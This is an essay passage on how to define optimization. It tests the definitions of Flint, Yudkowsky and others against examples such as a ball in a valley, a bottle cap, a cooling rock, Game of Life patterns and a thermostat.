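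The gradient is less tidy than this suggests because, as Flint acknowledges, the robot also brings new weaknesses. Few microscopic changes to a ball and a valley would keep the ball from reaching the bottom, but cutting a wire or flipping one bit of memory could disable the robot. If the robot merely stops working, the ball still rolls down an open slope, but if someone reverses a sign in its code, the robot may carry the ball to the highest point. Adding the robot therefore makes the system more robust to barriers but less robust to tiny changes in its parts, and calling it more robust overall means giving more weight to the barriers.

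Retargetability is a harder test for the claim that the two systems differ only in degree, because making the valley more robust doesn't make it easier to retarget. If someone digs the valley ten times deeper, the ball will withstand harder kicks and stronger winds, but moving the lowest point will take more digging than before. By contrast, reversing that sign in the robot's code gives the whole system a new target, which it pursues just as robustly.

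But some cases fall in between. A marble run may have a light flap at a fork that sends every marble into the left or right tray, and flicking the flap changes where all later marbles end up. In an online argument about whether water flowing downhill optimizes anything, one participant said it does not, because it is hard to imagine changing what counts as downhill, but was willing to reconsider for iron balls on a table with magnets underneath, where moving the magnets would change the result.

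So Flint is right that there is no sharp line, but placing the ball and the robot takes at least two scales, and a system can change greatly on one without changing on the other. Dovetail's page lists robustness and retargetability separately for this purpose. It applies both only to systems that contain an optimizer, meaning a specific region to which one can attribute the optimization. The robot is such a region. The ball's motion depends on gravity, the ground and friction together, so it is doubtful whether anyone can measure the ball's robustness on Dovetail's terms.

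### Ten bits or none

Suppose someone puts the ball down at a random point in the 10-meter valley, and it comes to rest within a 1-centimeter interval around the lowest point. That interval is one thousandth of the valley. If we rank positions by how close they are to the lowest point and use random placement as the baseline, the optimization power is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits.

This baseline is defensible because the definition depends on how probable the outcome would be without the process. If the process consists of gravity and friction, a ball without them would stay where someone put it, and one placement in 1,000 would be in the interval.

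But a physicist would expect a ball in a valley to roll down and stop. If the baseline includes gravity and friction, the ball was practically certain to end up in the interval, and its optimization power is 0 bits.

A third baseline includes gravity but not friction, so the ball swings from rim to rim forever. The chance of finding it in the interval at a random moment is about one in 1,570, because it moves fastest at the bottom and spends little time there. Compared with this baseline, the damped ball scores 10.6 bits, all due to friction.

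The choice of state space can affect the score as much as the baseline does. Including velocity adds about 9 bits if the baseline spreads velocities evenly between −2.5 and 2.5 meters per second and the target allows only half a centimeter per second in either direction. The same ball in the same valley then scores about 19 bits. The score also depends on precision, because in the model each halving of the swing adds one bit of position. The score therefore rises by one bit about every seven seconds for as long as one waits.

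None of these scores measures sophistication. Suppose a wall just to the left of the target interval stops every ball that starts on that side, and the robot lifts each of them over. The robot raises the share of balls that reach the bottom from about half to all, so it adds 1 bit. Gravity and friction are much less clever but scored 10 bits, because their result was compared with random placement.

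The definitions also differ on a valley with two dips. If the ball settles in the shallower dip, and 30% of the valley lies at or below that level, its resting place scores only 1.7 bits under an ordering by height. Flint's definition does not distinguish between the dips, because both low points belong to the target set.

### Is it enough that a ball is predictable?

One objection is that a ball's descent is too simple and predictable to count as optimization. Yudkowsky discussed this kind of objection in the comments on his 2008 post about measuring optimization power. A reader had suggested that an optimizer able to find the highest of many peaks must be more powerful than one that only climbs the nearest hill, even if both reach equally improbable points. Yudkowsky replied that this concerns how much effort a search takes, whereas his formula measures only how small a target the search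 hit. He added that one mind may be unable to solve a problem that another can solve with a short program, "like water running downhill".

He then argued that the objection leads to an absurd conclusion. Programmers had recently written a program that plays provably correct checkers from the usual starting position. If a deterministic solution meant that no optimization was needed, then playing checkers would need none. He later said that he considers the checkers program an optimization process, and a maximally powerful one for that one task, and that its being deterministic is irrelevant.

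Predictability alone therefore doesn't disqualify the ball. These comments leave open whether water running downhill is itself optimization, and here his condition that there be no simpler description matters more. The equation of motion gives the ball's position at every moment, including before it settles, without referring to a goal. Adding that the ball wants to be at the bottom would lengthen the description and would not improve its predictions.

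If the valley is full of boulders, an onlooker might be unable to predict a single bounce and still be confident about where the ball will finish. Yudkowsky expects talk of optimization to be useful in this situation, but "things roll downhill until friction stops them" is just as short as a description of the ball's goal and gives the same prediction. The ball therefore still fails this condition, even though it scores 10 bits on the formula when the baseline is random placement.

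### Billiard balls

Flint rejects the billiard table because moving one rolling ball changes where the balls come to rest. He concludes that, unlike the ball in the valley, the table is not robust along any dimension.

The equation for the valley also covers one ball on a flat table. With no slope, V′(x) is zero and only friction remains, so a ball that starts at x₀ with velocity v₀ stops at

x₀ + m v₀/c

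Moving the ball 5 centimeters to the left at the start moves its resting place 5 centimeters to the left. Friction removes all of its velocity but doesn't correct its position. With many balls, collisions magnify small differences, and the final arrangement becomes practically impossible to predict.

Flint is right about positions. But however the balls start and however often someone pushes one of them, they all come to rest once the pushing stops. The states in which every ball is at rest are a small subset of all states of motion, and the table returns to that subset after a disturbance. In terms of velocity, the billiard table is therefore as good an optimizing system as the ball in the valley. This contradicts Flint's statement that the table has no robust dimensions, because every velocity is a robust dimension.

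The score depends on the same choice. If the ordering ranks a table with every ball at rest above all others, and the baseline and precision for each velocity component match those used for the ball in the valley, then each ball contributes about 18 bits, because it can move in two directions. Sixteen balls contribute about 287 bits. If the ordering instead ranks one particular arrangement of the balls highest, a typical game ends far from it and scores close to zero.

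Flint notes that some systems, such as the ball in the valley, converge along some dimensions and not others. He says he has not found out whether dynamical systems theory studies attractors of this kind. Kosoy replies in a review that it does, and that they are completely standard. The Waterloo slides give the example of a line attractor, used to model the neural integrator, a network involved in memory. A system with a line attractor returns to the line after a disturbance but can rest anywhere along it. The resting billiard balls behave the same way, except that a set of possible arrangements takes the place of the line.

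A reader of Flint's essay reversed the example by removing friction. On a frictionless table with pockets, the balls would keep bouncing until they dropped in, except for any that settled into a repeating path. The target set would then be the states with every ball in a pocket, and friction would count as a perturbation that can prevent the system from reaching it. Whether friction helps or hinders the system therefore depends on the choice of target set, which Flint's definition doesn't specify.

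### The satellite

Flint also rejects the satellite, because it does not return to its old orbit after a push. Later in the essay, when he compares his terms with those of dynamical systems theory, he describes a limit cycle as a system that eventually loops stably through a sequence of states in the target set, "such as a satellite in orbit". The two passages contradict each other if applied to the same satellite.

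A limit cycle is a closed loop of states with no other closed loops right beside it. If it is stable, nearby paths spiral toward it. The pendulum of a grandfather clock has a stable limit cycle. Friction takes energy from each swing, and a falling weight gives some back through the clock's mechanism. If the swing is too wide, friction takes more energy than the weight supplies and the swing shrinks; if it is too narrow, the reverse happens. The pendulum therefore settles into the same swing from many different starts, provided the first swing is wide enough to work the mechanism.

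An ideal satellite, on which only the Earth's gravity acts, has no equivalent of the friction or the falling weight. It keeps its energy and could follow any of countless neighboring orbits equally well. Suppose it circles at an altitude of 400 kilometers and someone increases its speed by 10 meters per second. The opposite side of its orbit rises by about 35 kilometers and stays there. Because the satellite does not return to its original orbit, that orbit is not a limit cycle. A frictionless ball likewise repeats one cycle until a nudge moves it to another. Flint's first verdict is therefore correct for an ideal satellite, and his later example is a mistake.

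Real satellites in low orbits experience friction because they pass through the thin upper atmosphere. The reader who imagined the billiard table without friction also pointed out that such a satellite is like a ball in a valley, whose target set is "a scorched pile of junk" on the Earth's surface. If the satellite has thrusters that correct its orbit, and we count them as part of the system, the orbit becomes a target that the satellite returns to by feedback. If we instead take the crash site as the target, the same thrusters are a perturbation.

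### Attractors as dull optimizers

If friction and a dip in the ground are enough to make a rolling ball an optimizer, the word covers many things. *Defining optimization* acknowledges that most definitions will count any path that starts in the basin of an attractor as optimizing, and that very simple systems of this kind are poor examples of what people mean by the word. People are interested in optimization because it seems unusual, surprising or impressive. Dovetail's researchers nonetheless "tend to bite this bullet" and say that attractors are optimizers, with agents as the more interesting class.

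This definition does not depend on the observer, because a ball has an attractor however much physics the observer knows, even though that knowledge affects how surprising the descent is. Yudkowsky's condition does depend on the observer, and it gives the opposite result for the ball because someone who already has a simple description of it has no use for calling it an optimizer. People who accept different definitions can agree about everything the ball does and still disagree about whether to call it an optimizer.

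Calling the ball an optimizer doesn't explain how it differs from an agent. In her review, Kosoy complains that Flint treats goal-directed agents as a distinct class without explaining the distinction, and she proposes that agency is optimization plus learning. On her account, an agent can steer toward an outcome in any of a class of possible worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. A ball in a valley with two dips settles in one even if the other is much deeper, and it settles in the same one every time it is released from the same spot. A robot that could explore the valley might find the deeper dip and carry the ball over the hump between them.

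## Bottle caps and cooling rocks

If a ball rolling into a valley counts as optimization, a bottle cap and a cooling rock may count as well. Critics have raised one of these examples against each definition. A bottle cap keeps water in a tiny part of the space it could fill, so the cap seems to count as an optimizer under the target-narrowing definition. A hot rock cools to the temperature of the surrounding air whatever temperature it starts at, so the rock and the air seem to count as an optimizing system under the basin-of-attraction definition. Few people would call either one optimization. Whether the definitions can exclude them depends largely on what counts as a small target and which variables we use to measure it.

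### The cap and the liver

In 2018, Daniel Filan was looking for a definition of optimization that someone could check by reading a program's source code. He worried that an automatic training process might produce a program that did optimization of its own without its makers noticing. His first step was to argue against a family of definitions that includes Yudkowsky's, using an example he credits to another researcher, Abram Demski. The argument has five steps:

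1. On these definitions, a system optimizes an objective to the extent that the objective scores much higher than it would if the system didn't exist or did something random.
2. Water stays in a bottle much more reliably with a cap on than with no cap, a loose cap or a cap with a hole in it.
3. The cap therefore optimizes for the water staying in the bottle.
4. But a cap is only a rigid object. The optimizer was whoever designed it to keep water in.
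5. The definitions are therefore wrong.

Yudkowsky's formula gives the cap a far higher score than the 20 bits it gave the outcome pump with its coins. Suppose a one-liter bottle holds half a liter of water and stands in a dry, sealed room of 50 cubic meters. Without the cap, the water would eventually evaporate and spread through the room, and each molecule would have a 1 in 50,000 chance of being in the bottle at a given moment. Keeping one molecule in the bottle therefore scores 15.6 bits. Half a liter contains about 1.7 × 10²⁵ molecules, so keeping them all there scores about 2.6 × 10²⁶ bits.

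The fourth step rests on intuition, and someone who accepts the rolling ball as an optimizer could accept the cap too. Filan thinks the example isn't very compelling for a different reason. Yudkowsky also requires that no simpler description avoid talk of optimization, and "a rigid object of a certain shape" is simpler. Filan is uncomfortable with this answer, because a system can be easy to predict from its code and still optimize. His later example was UCB, a standard algorithm for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, which still seems to him to be an optimization algorithm even though he can understand it completely and reproduce it at will.

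His second example is his own liver, which is too complicated to dismiss as a rigid object. Without a working liver he would die and earn nothing, so his bank balance is much higher than it would be if the liver were missing or behaved at random. It is also hard to think of anything the liver could do that would make him much richer, given how the rest of his body works. Yet it seems wrong to describe the liver as optimizing his bank balance, and better to say that it breaks down toxins, makes proteins and helps with digestion.

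One commenter suggested that the liver affects the bank balance only through health, so we should think of it as optimizing health. We can test this with cases where money and health don't go together. If someone offered Filan a million dollars for his liver to stop processing alcohol, the liver would go on processing it. A hermit's liver does the same job with no bank account at all. Money therefore predicts the liver's behavior only where money and health go together. This matters for Yudkowsky's compression condition, because a supposed goal has to help predict later events, but not for his formula, which depends only on the outcome.

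Another commenter proposed the weaker conclusion that the cap and the liver are products of optimizers (a designer and evolution) rather than optimizers themselves. Filan agreed that this was important, but not that a higher score was enough to show that an optimizer had produced something. For example, there are more Holiday Inns than there would be without the Earth's crust, but no hotel optimizer produced the crust.

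### Water that stays and water that comes back

Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap because the basin of attraction is no larger than the target set. The cap keeps water in the bottle but does not return spilled water to it. *The ground of optimization* compares the capped bottle to a rock on a beach, whose molecules stay together but did not gather there from a wide range of other arrangements.

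One critic of the essay objected that Flint gets this result by choosing the basin himself. She proposed counting every arrangement of the water in a sealed room, inside or outside the bottle. She then imagined a cap that lets water molecules in but not out. Molecules bouncing around the room would eventually hit the cap and pass through, until all the water was in the bottle.

Her example shows that we should not choose the basin freely. Once we have fixed the target set, we can take the basin to be the largest set of states from which the system reaches the target. The ordinary cap's basin is still only the states with the water already inside, while the special cap's basin includes every arrangement in the room. The verdict then depends on how each cap behaves, as the critic wanted.

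A second commenter imagined water in an upturned cap. The water evaporates, so the cap ends up dry from many starting states, and in a sealed container the vapor might condense into a small puddle somewhere else. Flint replied that his example concerned a cap on a bottle. But he agreed that a container would be an optimizing system if someone had built it to evaporate water poured anywhere inside and condense it in one central place. He compared it to the rolling ball, which also has nothing resembling agency.

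A dehumidifier is roughly this kind of machine. If someone spills a glass of water on the floor of a closed room, much of it evaporates and ends up in the machine's tank. The bottle cap also keeps water in a container but, unlike the dehumidifier, it doesn't bring back water that has escaped.

A commenter on Filan's post also used robustness to distinguish optimizers from other things. He imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, which would stay on its bottle in far more circumstances than an ordinary cap, including when people were determined to remove it. Someone asked in reply how he was counting circumstances, since a boulder outperforms a human in many of them. Measuring the size of the target raises a counting problem too.

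The person earning money, together with the rest of the economy, is an optimizing system, because the person can overcome many obstacles on the way to a high bank balance. The liver is necessary for this, but Flint doesn't say whether it is the part doing the optimizing. He compares the question to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. This dismisses the question too quickly, since his own measures separate some parts from others. A small change to a person's brain might make them pursue something other than money just as capably, while a small change to the liver can make them ill but won't give them a new goal. There is therefore more reason to call the brain the optimizing part than the liver, even if the brain's boundary is vague.

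### An optimizer that makes no difference

The cap and the liver are meant to pass the comparison with their own absence without optimizing. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan looks for the opposite, an optimizer that fails the comparison. He adapts a type of thought experiment named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so. A neuroscientist had secretly put a chip in her brain that would have forced her to shoot if she had decided against it. She could not have done otherwise, but she still seems responsible, because the chip never had to act.

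In Filan's version, he is playing the board game Go. He considers the consequences of various moves and picks ones that make him more likely to win. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him and will take over if Filan vanishes or starts playing very badly. Removing Filan would therefore make his side more likely to win. A definition that compares the result with what would happen without him implies that he isn't optimizing to win, and might even suggest that he is optimizing to lose.

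Suppose Shin would win 99% of the time. If the baseline is the game without Filan, a win by Filan scores only about 0.01 bits. Yudkowsky's baseline is less vulnerable to this problem because it excludes every optimizer, including Shin and Filan, so a win scores many bits. But to use this baseline we must already know which things are optimizers, so it can't help us decide whether a doubtful case is one.

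Backups cause the same problem in processes without agents. Suppose a machine beside a valley will push a ball to the bottom if the ball fails to roll there. If the slope were missing, the machine would still get the ball to the bottom. By this comparison, the slope makes no difference to where the ball ends up, even though the ball actually rolls down it and the machine never acts.

A commenter was not convinced by the Go example. He argued that if Filan's real goal is for his side to win, he is optimizing poorly by not letting Shin play, but if he wants to win by himself or have fun, he may be optimizing well. To stop this reasoning from justifying any behavior, the commenter would allow only simple goals. He conceded that the approach has difficulty with mistaken agents, and Filan is one, since he doesn't know that Shin is there.

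Filan thinks Flint's definition handles the case, though perhaps only if his opponent is weaker than he is. From many positions on the board, the game moves toward a win for his side, and it keeps doing so after a setback. But Flint's definition applies to the whole room. If Filan fell asleep and Shin played every move, the room would still be an optimizing system with the same target set. The definition correctly classifies the room without attributing any of the optimization to Filan.

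### Rocks cool and leaves rot

A commenter on Flint's essay argued that his definition could classify almost anything as an optimizer. A leaf decomposes into dirt from nearly any initial condition. People grow wrinkled, an unsharpened knife gets duller with use, and a hot rock cools to air temperature. The commenter said we can call anything that reliably changes with age an optimizer for whatever goes with being old.

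The rock makes the best test because its behavior is so simple. Let T be its temperature and A the temperature of the air, and treat A as constant. To a good approximation,

dT/dt = −k(T − A)

where k is a positive constant. Suppose the gap between rock and air halves every hour. A rock at 520°C in air at 20°C comes within half a degree of the air after ten hours. If someone reheats it with a blowtorch, it cools again. The quantity (T − A)² never rises while the rock is left alone, so it is a Lyapunov function, as energy was for the ball. If the baseline spreads the rock's temperature evenly over a range of 1,000 degrees, ending within half a degree of the air scores about 10 bits, as the ball did against random placement.

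Flint replied that we have to consider the rock and the air together. Most arrangements of their particles give both nearly the same temperature, so the target set is almost the whole state space rather than a small part of it. He made the same argument about decay, since most configurations of a leaf's matter are disordered.

As a toy example, suppose the rock and the air each have three places that can hold energy, and six identical units of energy are shared among the six places. There are 462 ways to distribute them. Only 28 put all six units in the rock, while 280 give the rock two, three or four. A real rock has so many particles that nearly all arrangements leave the rock and the air at almost exactly the same temperature. If the baseline treats all of these arrangements as equally likely, the cooled rock scores close to 0 bits.

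The rock's target is therefore narrow if the state space records only its temperature and enormous if the state space lists every particle, though both descriptions are accurate.

Flint's reply would also rule out the rolling ball, which he accepts as an optimizer. Another commenter pointed out that entropy also increases when a ball comes to rest, because there are vastly more ways to spread energy among vibrating atoms than to keep it in the ball's motion. The ball released at the rim of the valley turns about 3 joules into heat. At room temperature, this raises the entropy of the surroundings by about 10²¹ bits, while the ball's position and velocity narrow by about 19 bits. If we count every particle, the states with the ball at rest fill almost the whole space, just as the states with a cool rock do. Flint treats the two cases differently because he describes the ball by its position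 and the rock by its particles.

The reply does not apply to one of the original commenter's examples, a program that shows a welcome message only the first time someone runs it. The program might store a 0 before showing the message and a 1 afterward. Whichever value is stored at the start, running the program leaves a 1, and if someone changes it back to 0, the next run restores the 1. The target is one of only two possible states, so it is not small, but the program does not reach it by drifting toward the most common arrangement.

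### Narrowing one thing spreads another

The physics behind these cases is Liouville's theorem, which applies to the phase space of a mechanical system. Each point in that space gives three position coordinates and three momentum coordinates for every particle. As an isolated system evolves under the laws of motion, any set of these points may stretch and twist, but its volume stays the same.

Yudkowsky illustrates the theorem with a small count in *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition* (2008). System X has eight possible states and system Y has four. At first X is certainly in state 1, while Y could be in any of its four states, so there are four possibilities for the pair. The laws of motion then send them to four different places:

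| Start | End |
|---|---|
| X1, Y1 | X2, Y1 |
| X1, Y2 | X4, Y1 |
| X1, Y3 | X6, Y1 |
| X1, Y4 | X8, Y1 |

Y has narrowed from four states to one, and X has spread from one state to four. Yudkowsky says that this is how a refrigerator works. Y's entropy has fallen from 2 bits to 0, and X's has risen from 0 bits to 2. An observer who knows only that X is somewhere between states 2 and 8 has seven possibilities to consider, so for that observer total entropy has risen from 2 bits to 2.8. Under the theorem, no rule can send all four starting points to the same end point, because Y would then narrow without anything else spreading.

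A physically possible process must do more than take different starting points to different end points. In the comments on a later repost of the essay, someone asked why a freezer couldn't halve the velocity of every particle. No two states would merge, so no information would be lost. The reply was that physicists have found that the laws of motion also preserve phase-space volume. Halving a particle's velocity in all three directions would shrink its share of that volume to an eighth.

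The theorem also rules out the critic's special bottle cap, at least as a passive piece of material. A molecule found in the bottle might have been there all along or might have come in through the cap. *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* explains the problem using Maxwell's demon, an imaginary gatekeeper that sorts gas molecules by opening and closing a small door. Since the laws of motion are reversible, something must preserve the difference between the molecules' possible pasts, so the demon's memory fills up as it sorts. If the demon already has a record of where the molecules are, it can use it to sort them without further increasing entropy. A cap with neither a memory nor a record would have to release heat instead. The dehumidifier collects water without breaking the theorem because it uses electricity and warms the room.

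### Can a closed system have a small target?

Flint introduces an optimizing system as a physically closed system, and he requires the target set to be smaller than the basin. These two requirements conflict. By Liouville's theorem, a set of states in a closed system keeps the same phase-space volume as it evolves. If every state in the basin has reached the target set by a certain time, the target set must therefore be at least as large as the basin. *Jaynes on Entropy*, a post on the work of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, uses the same reasoning to derive the second law of thermodynamics. If every state that fits one description reliably evolves into some state that fits another, the second description must cover at least as much phase space as the first.

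If size means phase-space volume, then no closed mechanical system meets Flint's definition, including his sealed chamber of builders. Judging the system only up to a fixed time doesn't help, since the theorem holds at every moment. Flint also considers assuming an external power source. This can help only if heat can also leave the system, because supplying energy doesn't by itself remove entropy.

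Another solution is to measure the target in only some of the variables. Yudkowsky takes this approach in *Measuring Optimization Power*, describing optimization as moving entropy out of the variables we care about and into "residual variables that you don't care about". He adds that if our preferences did not divide the world this way, the second law would prevent us from optimizing anything. For example, a person who cared equally about every detail of every particle could not make things better overall by cooling a drink, because the heat released elsewhere would do as much harm as the cooling did good.

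In his definition, the ordering makes this division. Flint's definition has no ordering, so the division depends on the state space, which the definition doesn't specify. The rock and the ball can both qualify as optimizers if we describe them by temperature and position, or both can fail to qualify if we list all the particles.

One could exclude the rock on physical grounds by requiring that a system stay away from equilibrium, the state it would settle into if left alone. A living tree needs sunlight to remain a tree, and a dehumidifier needs electricity to keep the air dry. This rule would exclude the rock and the leaf, but also the ball, which needs no energy to stay at the bottom.

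The universe as a whole has no surroundings to receive its waste heat. Flint considers a target set of all maximum-entropy states and finds that it includes nearly every possible configuration, excluding only rare ones with things like stars and galaxies. He concludes that the universe is not an optimizing system, or is at best an extremely weak one.

The critic who invented the special cap disagreed, arguing that a system that gets nearly everything in the basin into the target set is a strong optimizer, whatever the sizes of the two sets. But a target that includes almost every possibility is easy to reach. If it covers 99.9% of the possibilities and the baseline makes them all equally likely, reaching it scores about 0.001 bits. Flint's size requirement is meant to exclude such successes.

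In the discussion beneath *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* (2022), Altair points out that long-term optimization is impossible in a universe with reversible laws and a finite number of states. Under such laws, every state has exactly one predecessor and one successor. Paths therefore can't merge, and because there are finitely many states, each path must eventually return to its starting point. A system that began outside a target set and moved into it will therefore leave it again.

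### Death on a grid

The Game of Life is not reversible, because two different boards can turn into the same board one step later. Many states can therefore converge on one without anything spreading elsewhere, even when we count every cell. This makes it useful for testing Flint's definition without the problem of waste heat.

In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Vika Krakovna and Ramana Kumar match Flint's examples to patterns on the board. The bottle cap corresponds to the block, a square of four live cells that does nothing more specific than continue to exist and stays the same until something hits it. The satellite corresponds to the glider, which won't return to its old path after a collision redirects it. The ball in the valley corresponds to the eater, and the ball with a robot corresponds to a hypothetical mobile eater that would travel around looking for other patterns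 to consume.

Krakovna and Kumar originally included death among their examples of optimizing systems. A commenter objected that neither death nor high entropy is a small target, because there are too many ways to be dead or to have high entropy. They replied that they had meant a single state, the empty board, which boards with only small groups of live cells would reach. Their limit of three cells per group is slightly too high, because three cells in a row keep flipping between horizontal and vertical, and three in an L shape become a block. Groups of one or two die out if nothing else is nearby, so the empty board still has a large basin and is the smallest possible target.

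They then noticed a worse problem and removed the example. If stray cells die out on an empty board, they also die out in the empty areas around any other finite pattern. For example, a block with a few stray cells far away soon becomes just a block. By this standard every finite pattern is an optimizing system, including the block meant to represent the bottle cap. Krakovna and Kumar considered this result "not very interesting".

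The commenter was willing to accept it and gave a comparison from astronomy. If two planets 20 light-years away are about to collide, they will crash whatever people do on Earth in the meantime, so the universe reaches a state with crashed planets from a very wide range of starting states. But most of those starting states differ only in what is happening on Earth, which doesn't affect the planets. The choice of variables can therefore make a basin look wide, if irrelevant ones are included, or a target look narrow, if some are left out.

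Krakovna and Kumar consider measuring a target's size by counting its states, counting live cells, measuring the area a pattern covers, or using the length of the shortest program that describes it. These measures can give different results. The target "at most half the cells on this board are alive" takes only a few words to state but includes at least half of all possible boards, so it is small by description length and large by number of states.

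Under a reversible rule, stray cells couldn't simply disappear. Altair considers a collision between two spaceships, patterns that travel across the board, under such a rule. Some live cells must eventually leave the area of the collision. If none did, the area would be a closed system with finitely many states and would have to return to its starting state, but it started with two spaceships arriving from outside. An eater in that world could not remove every glider and end up alone on the board, because the escaping cells would have to preserve the differences between the gliders that had arrived.

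## Thermostats

A thermostat returns a room to a chosen temperature, much as a valley returns a ball to the valley's lowest point, but the thermostat relies on measurement. Long before Yudkowsky and Flint wrote their definitions, engineers and philosophers argued about whether this makes it a different kind of process from the ball.

### How the loop works

Many simple thermostats contain a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts as they warm, so the strip bends when the temperature changes. When the room is cold enough, the strip touches an electrical contact and completes the heater's circuit, until the room is warm enough for the strip to bend away and break the circuit. Turning the dial moves the contact.

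Suppose the dial is set to 19.5°C, so that the circuit closes when the room falls to 19°C and opens when it reaches 20°C. Let T be the room's temperature and A the temperature outdoors. Then

C dT/dt = P s − k(T − A)

C is the energy needed to warm the room by one degree, P is the heater's power, and s is 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off. The last term is the heat that escapes through the walls, which grows with the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. This example uses C = 0.5 kilowatt-hours per degree, k = 0.1 kilowatts per degree, P = 2.5 kilowatts and A = 5°C.

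With the heater off, the equation is the same as for the cooling rock. The room approaches the outdoor temperature of 5°C, and the gap between them halves about every three and a half hours. With the heater always on, the room approaches 30°C, which is 25 degrees warmer than outdoors and the temperature at which it loses 2.5 kilowatts. The room therefore converges without a thermostat, whether the heater is always off or always on. The thermostat changes where the room converges by switching the heater on and off, which keeps the temperature in a band that it would not stay in under either setting alone.

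The room takes about 21 minutes to cool from 20°C to 19°C and about 29 minutes to warm up again, so the heater runs 58% of the time. If the outdoor temperature drops to 0°C, an unheated room ends up five degrees colder, but the room with the thermostat stays between 19°C and 20°C, with its heater running 78% of the time.

The ball can't resist a steady disturbance the way a thermostat can. A steady wind moved the ball's resting place by a meter while it blew, but a steady change in the weather doesn't shift the room's temperature range. This resistance doesn't require a sensor, though, since a tub of ice water in a warm kitchen stays at 0°C until the ice has melted.

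### An opened window

Suppose someone opens the window a little, which raises k from 0.1 to 0.15. The room now loses heat 50% faster and soon falls to 19°C. The strip closes the circuit, but the heater can now warm the room to at most 21.7°C, so warming it back to 20°C takes about 94 minutes instead of 29. The heater runs 87% of the time, and the room stays in the band.

If someone then opens the window wide and k rises to 0.25, the heater can keep the room only 10 degrees warmer than outdoors. The circuit closes at 19°C and stays closed, and the room goes on cooling until it settles at 15°C. In general, the thermostat can hold the room at 19°C only if the heat loss at that temperature is no more than the heater's capacity:

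k(19 − A) ≤ P

With the window shut, this holds down to −6°C outdoors. With the window wide open, it holds only down to 9°C.

The room's starting temperature doesn't matter. A room at 40°C cools into the band and a room at 12°C warms into it. The basin therefore appears to have no edge if the state space lists only the room's temperature. The edge appears only when it also includes the weather and the window.

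The thermostat can also be disrupted by things that would not affect a ball. A lamp that warms the sensor by three degrees makes the room settle between 16°C and 17°C, because the loop keeps the sensor, not the room, between 19°C and 20°C. If an electrician wires the switch backward, so that the heater comes on above 20°C and goes off below 19°C, a room slightly too warm heats to 30°C and a room slightly too cold cools to 5°C.

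### Twenty degrees to one

Suppose the temperature outdoors is equally likely to be anywhere between 0°C and 20°C. The baseline is the unheated room, which eventually matches the temperature outdoors, so its temperature is spread evenly over the same range. With the thermostat, the room ends up between 19°C and 20°C. If the ordering ranks temperatures by how close they are to 19.5°C, one twentieth of the baseline range ranks at least as high as 19°C or 20°C, so the optimization power is log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits.

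The heater alone scores zero. If it runs at a constant 1.45 kilowatts, the room is always 14.5 degrees warmer than outdoors, so its temperature is spread evenly between 14.5°C and 34.5°C. That range is still 20 degrees wide, so the temperature still has a one in twenty chance of being in the band.

Turning the dial is enough to retarget the system, whereas retargeting a valley requires digging. With the dial at 16.5°C and the same heater and walls, the room settles between 16°C and 17°C and recovers from an opened window just as before. But this thermostat can't cool the room, so the room misses the new band on days when it is warmer than 17°C outdoors, which are 15% of the days in the baseline.

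Yudkowsky's further conditions are harder for the thermostat to meet. Knowing that the room stays near the number on the dial helps to predict its temperature. But the rule "the heater comes on below 19°C and goes off above 20°C" is about as short, doesn't mention a goal, and also explains what happens when the window is wide open. So the thermostat, like the ball, satisfies the formula but not the requirement that there be no simpler description.

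### Behavior controlled by its error

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposed a way to tell purposeful machines from other machines. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was unsuccessful, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback.

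In negative feedback, a system's error (the distance between its present state and a goal) controls its behavior in a way that reduces the error. Positive feedback adds to the original signal instead of correcting it, as in the room with the backward switch.

The essay first divides behavior into active, where the object itself supplies the energy of its output, and passive, where the energy comes from outside, as when someone throws a stone. Active behavior is either random or purposeful, and purposeful behavior either uses feedback on the way to the goal or doesn't. A target-seeking torpedo uses feedback, but a snake striking at a frog probably doesn't, because the strike is over before a signal from its eyes could correct it. Some feedback behavior is also predictive. A cat runs toward where the mouse will be, while an amoeba only follows whatever it is reacting to.

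On this scheme, the thermostat has feedback but no prediction, and the ball is ruled out at the first step because its behavior is passive. But whether an object's behavior counts as passive depends on where one draws the object's boundary. Rosenblueth and colleagues also call behavior passive when an object only controls energy that stays outside it, as in the soaring flight of a bird. The thermostat on the wall only controls the heater's energy, so it is passive by itself but active when considered together with an oil heater and its tank.

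They define "purposeful" behavior as behavior that "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and they admit that this is vague. Their examples make the meaning clearer. A clock is orderly and somebody made it for a purpose, but its own behavior isn't purposeful because there is no final condition toward which it moves. A roulette wheel's maker designed it to behave without purpose.

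A system with feedback can still miss its target. If a machine that follows a moving light turns too far, it receives an even stronger signal to turn back, and its swings may grow until it misses the light. The essay compares this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake harder as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. The thermostat in the model oscillates too, but its swings stay the same size because the switch responds as soon as the room reaches 19°C or 20°C. A real radiator stays hot for a while after the circuit opens, so the room overshoots the band a little.

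### Keeping the marble out

In *The Structure of Science* (1961) and later in *Goal-directed processes in biology* (1977), the philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to state what goal-directed systems have in common without mentioning minds or energy. He began with two properties, plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic if it can reach its goal from different starting points or by different paths, and persistent if it adjusts its behavior, within limits, when something threatens to keep it from the goal. His standard example is the water in human blood. If water rises much above 90% of the blood, the kidneys remove more of it, and if it falls much below, the kidneys remove less and the muscles release more.

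Plasticity and persistence are close to Flint's wide basin and his clause about perturbations, and they raise the same difficulty, since a marble in a bowl has both. Flint accepts this kind of result, but Nagel didn't. He argued that if almost every process that restores an equilibrium were goal-directed, the term would no longer distinguish anything and be superfluous.

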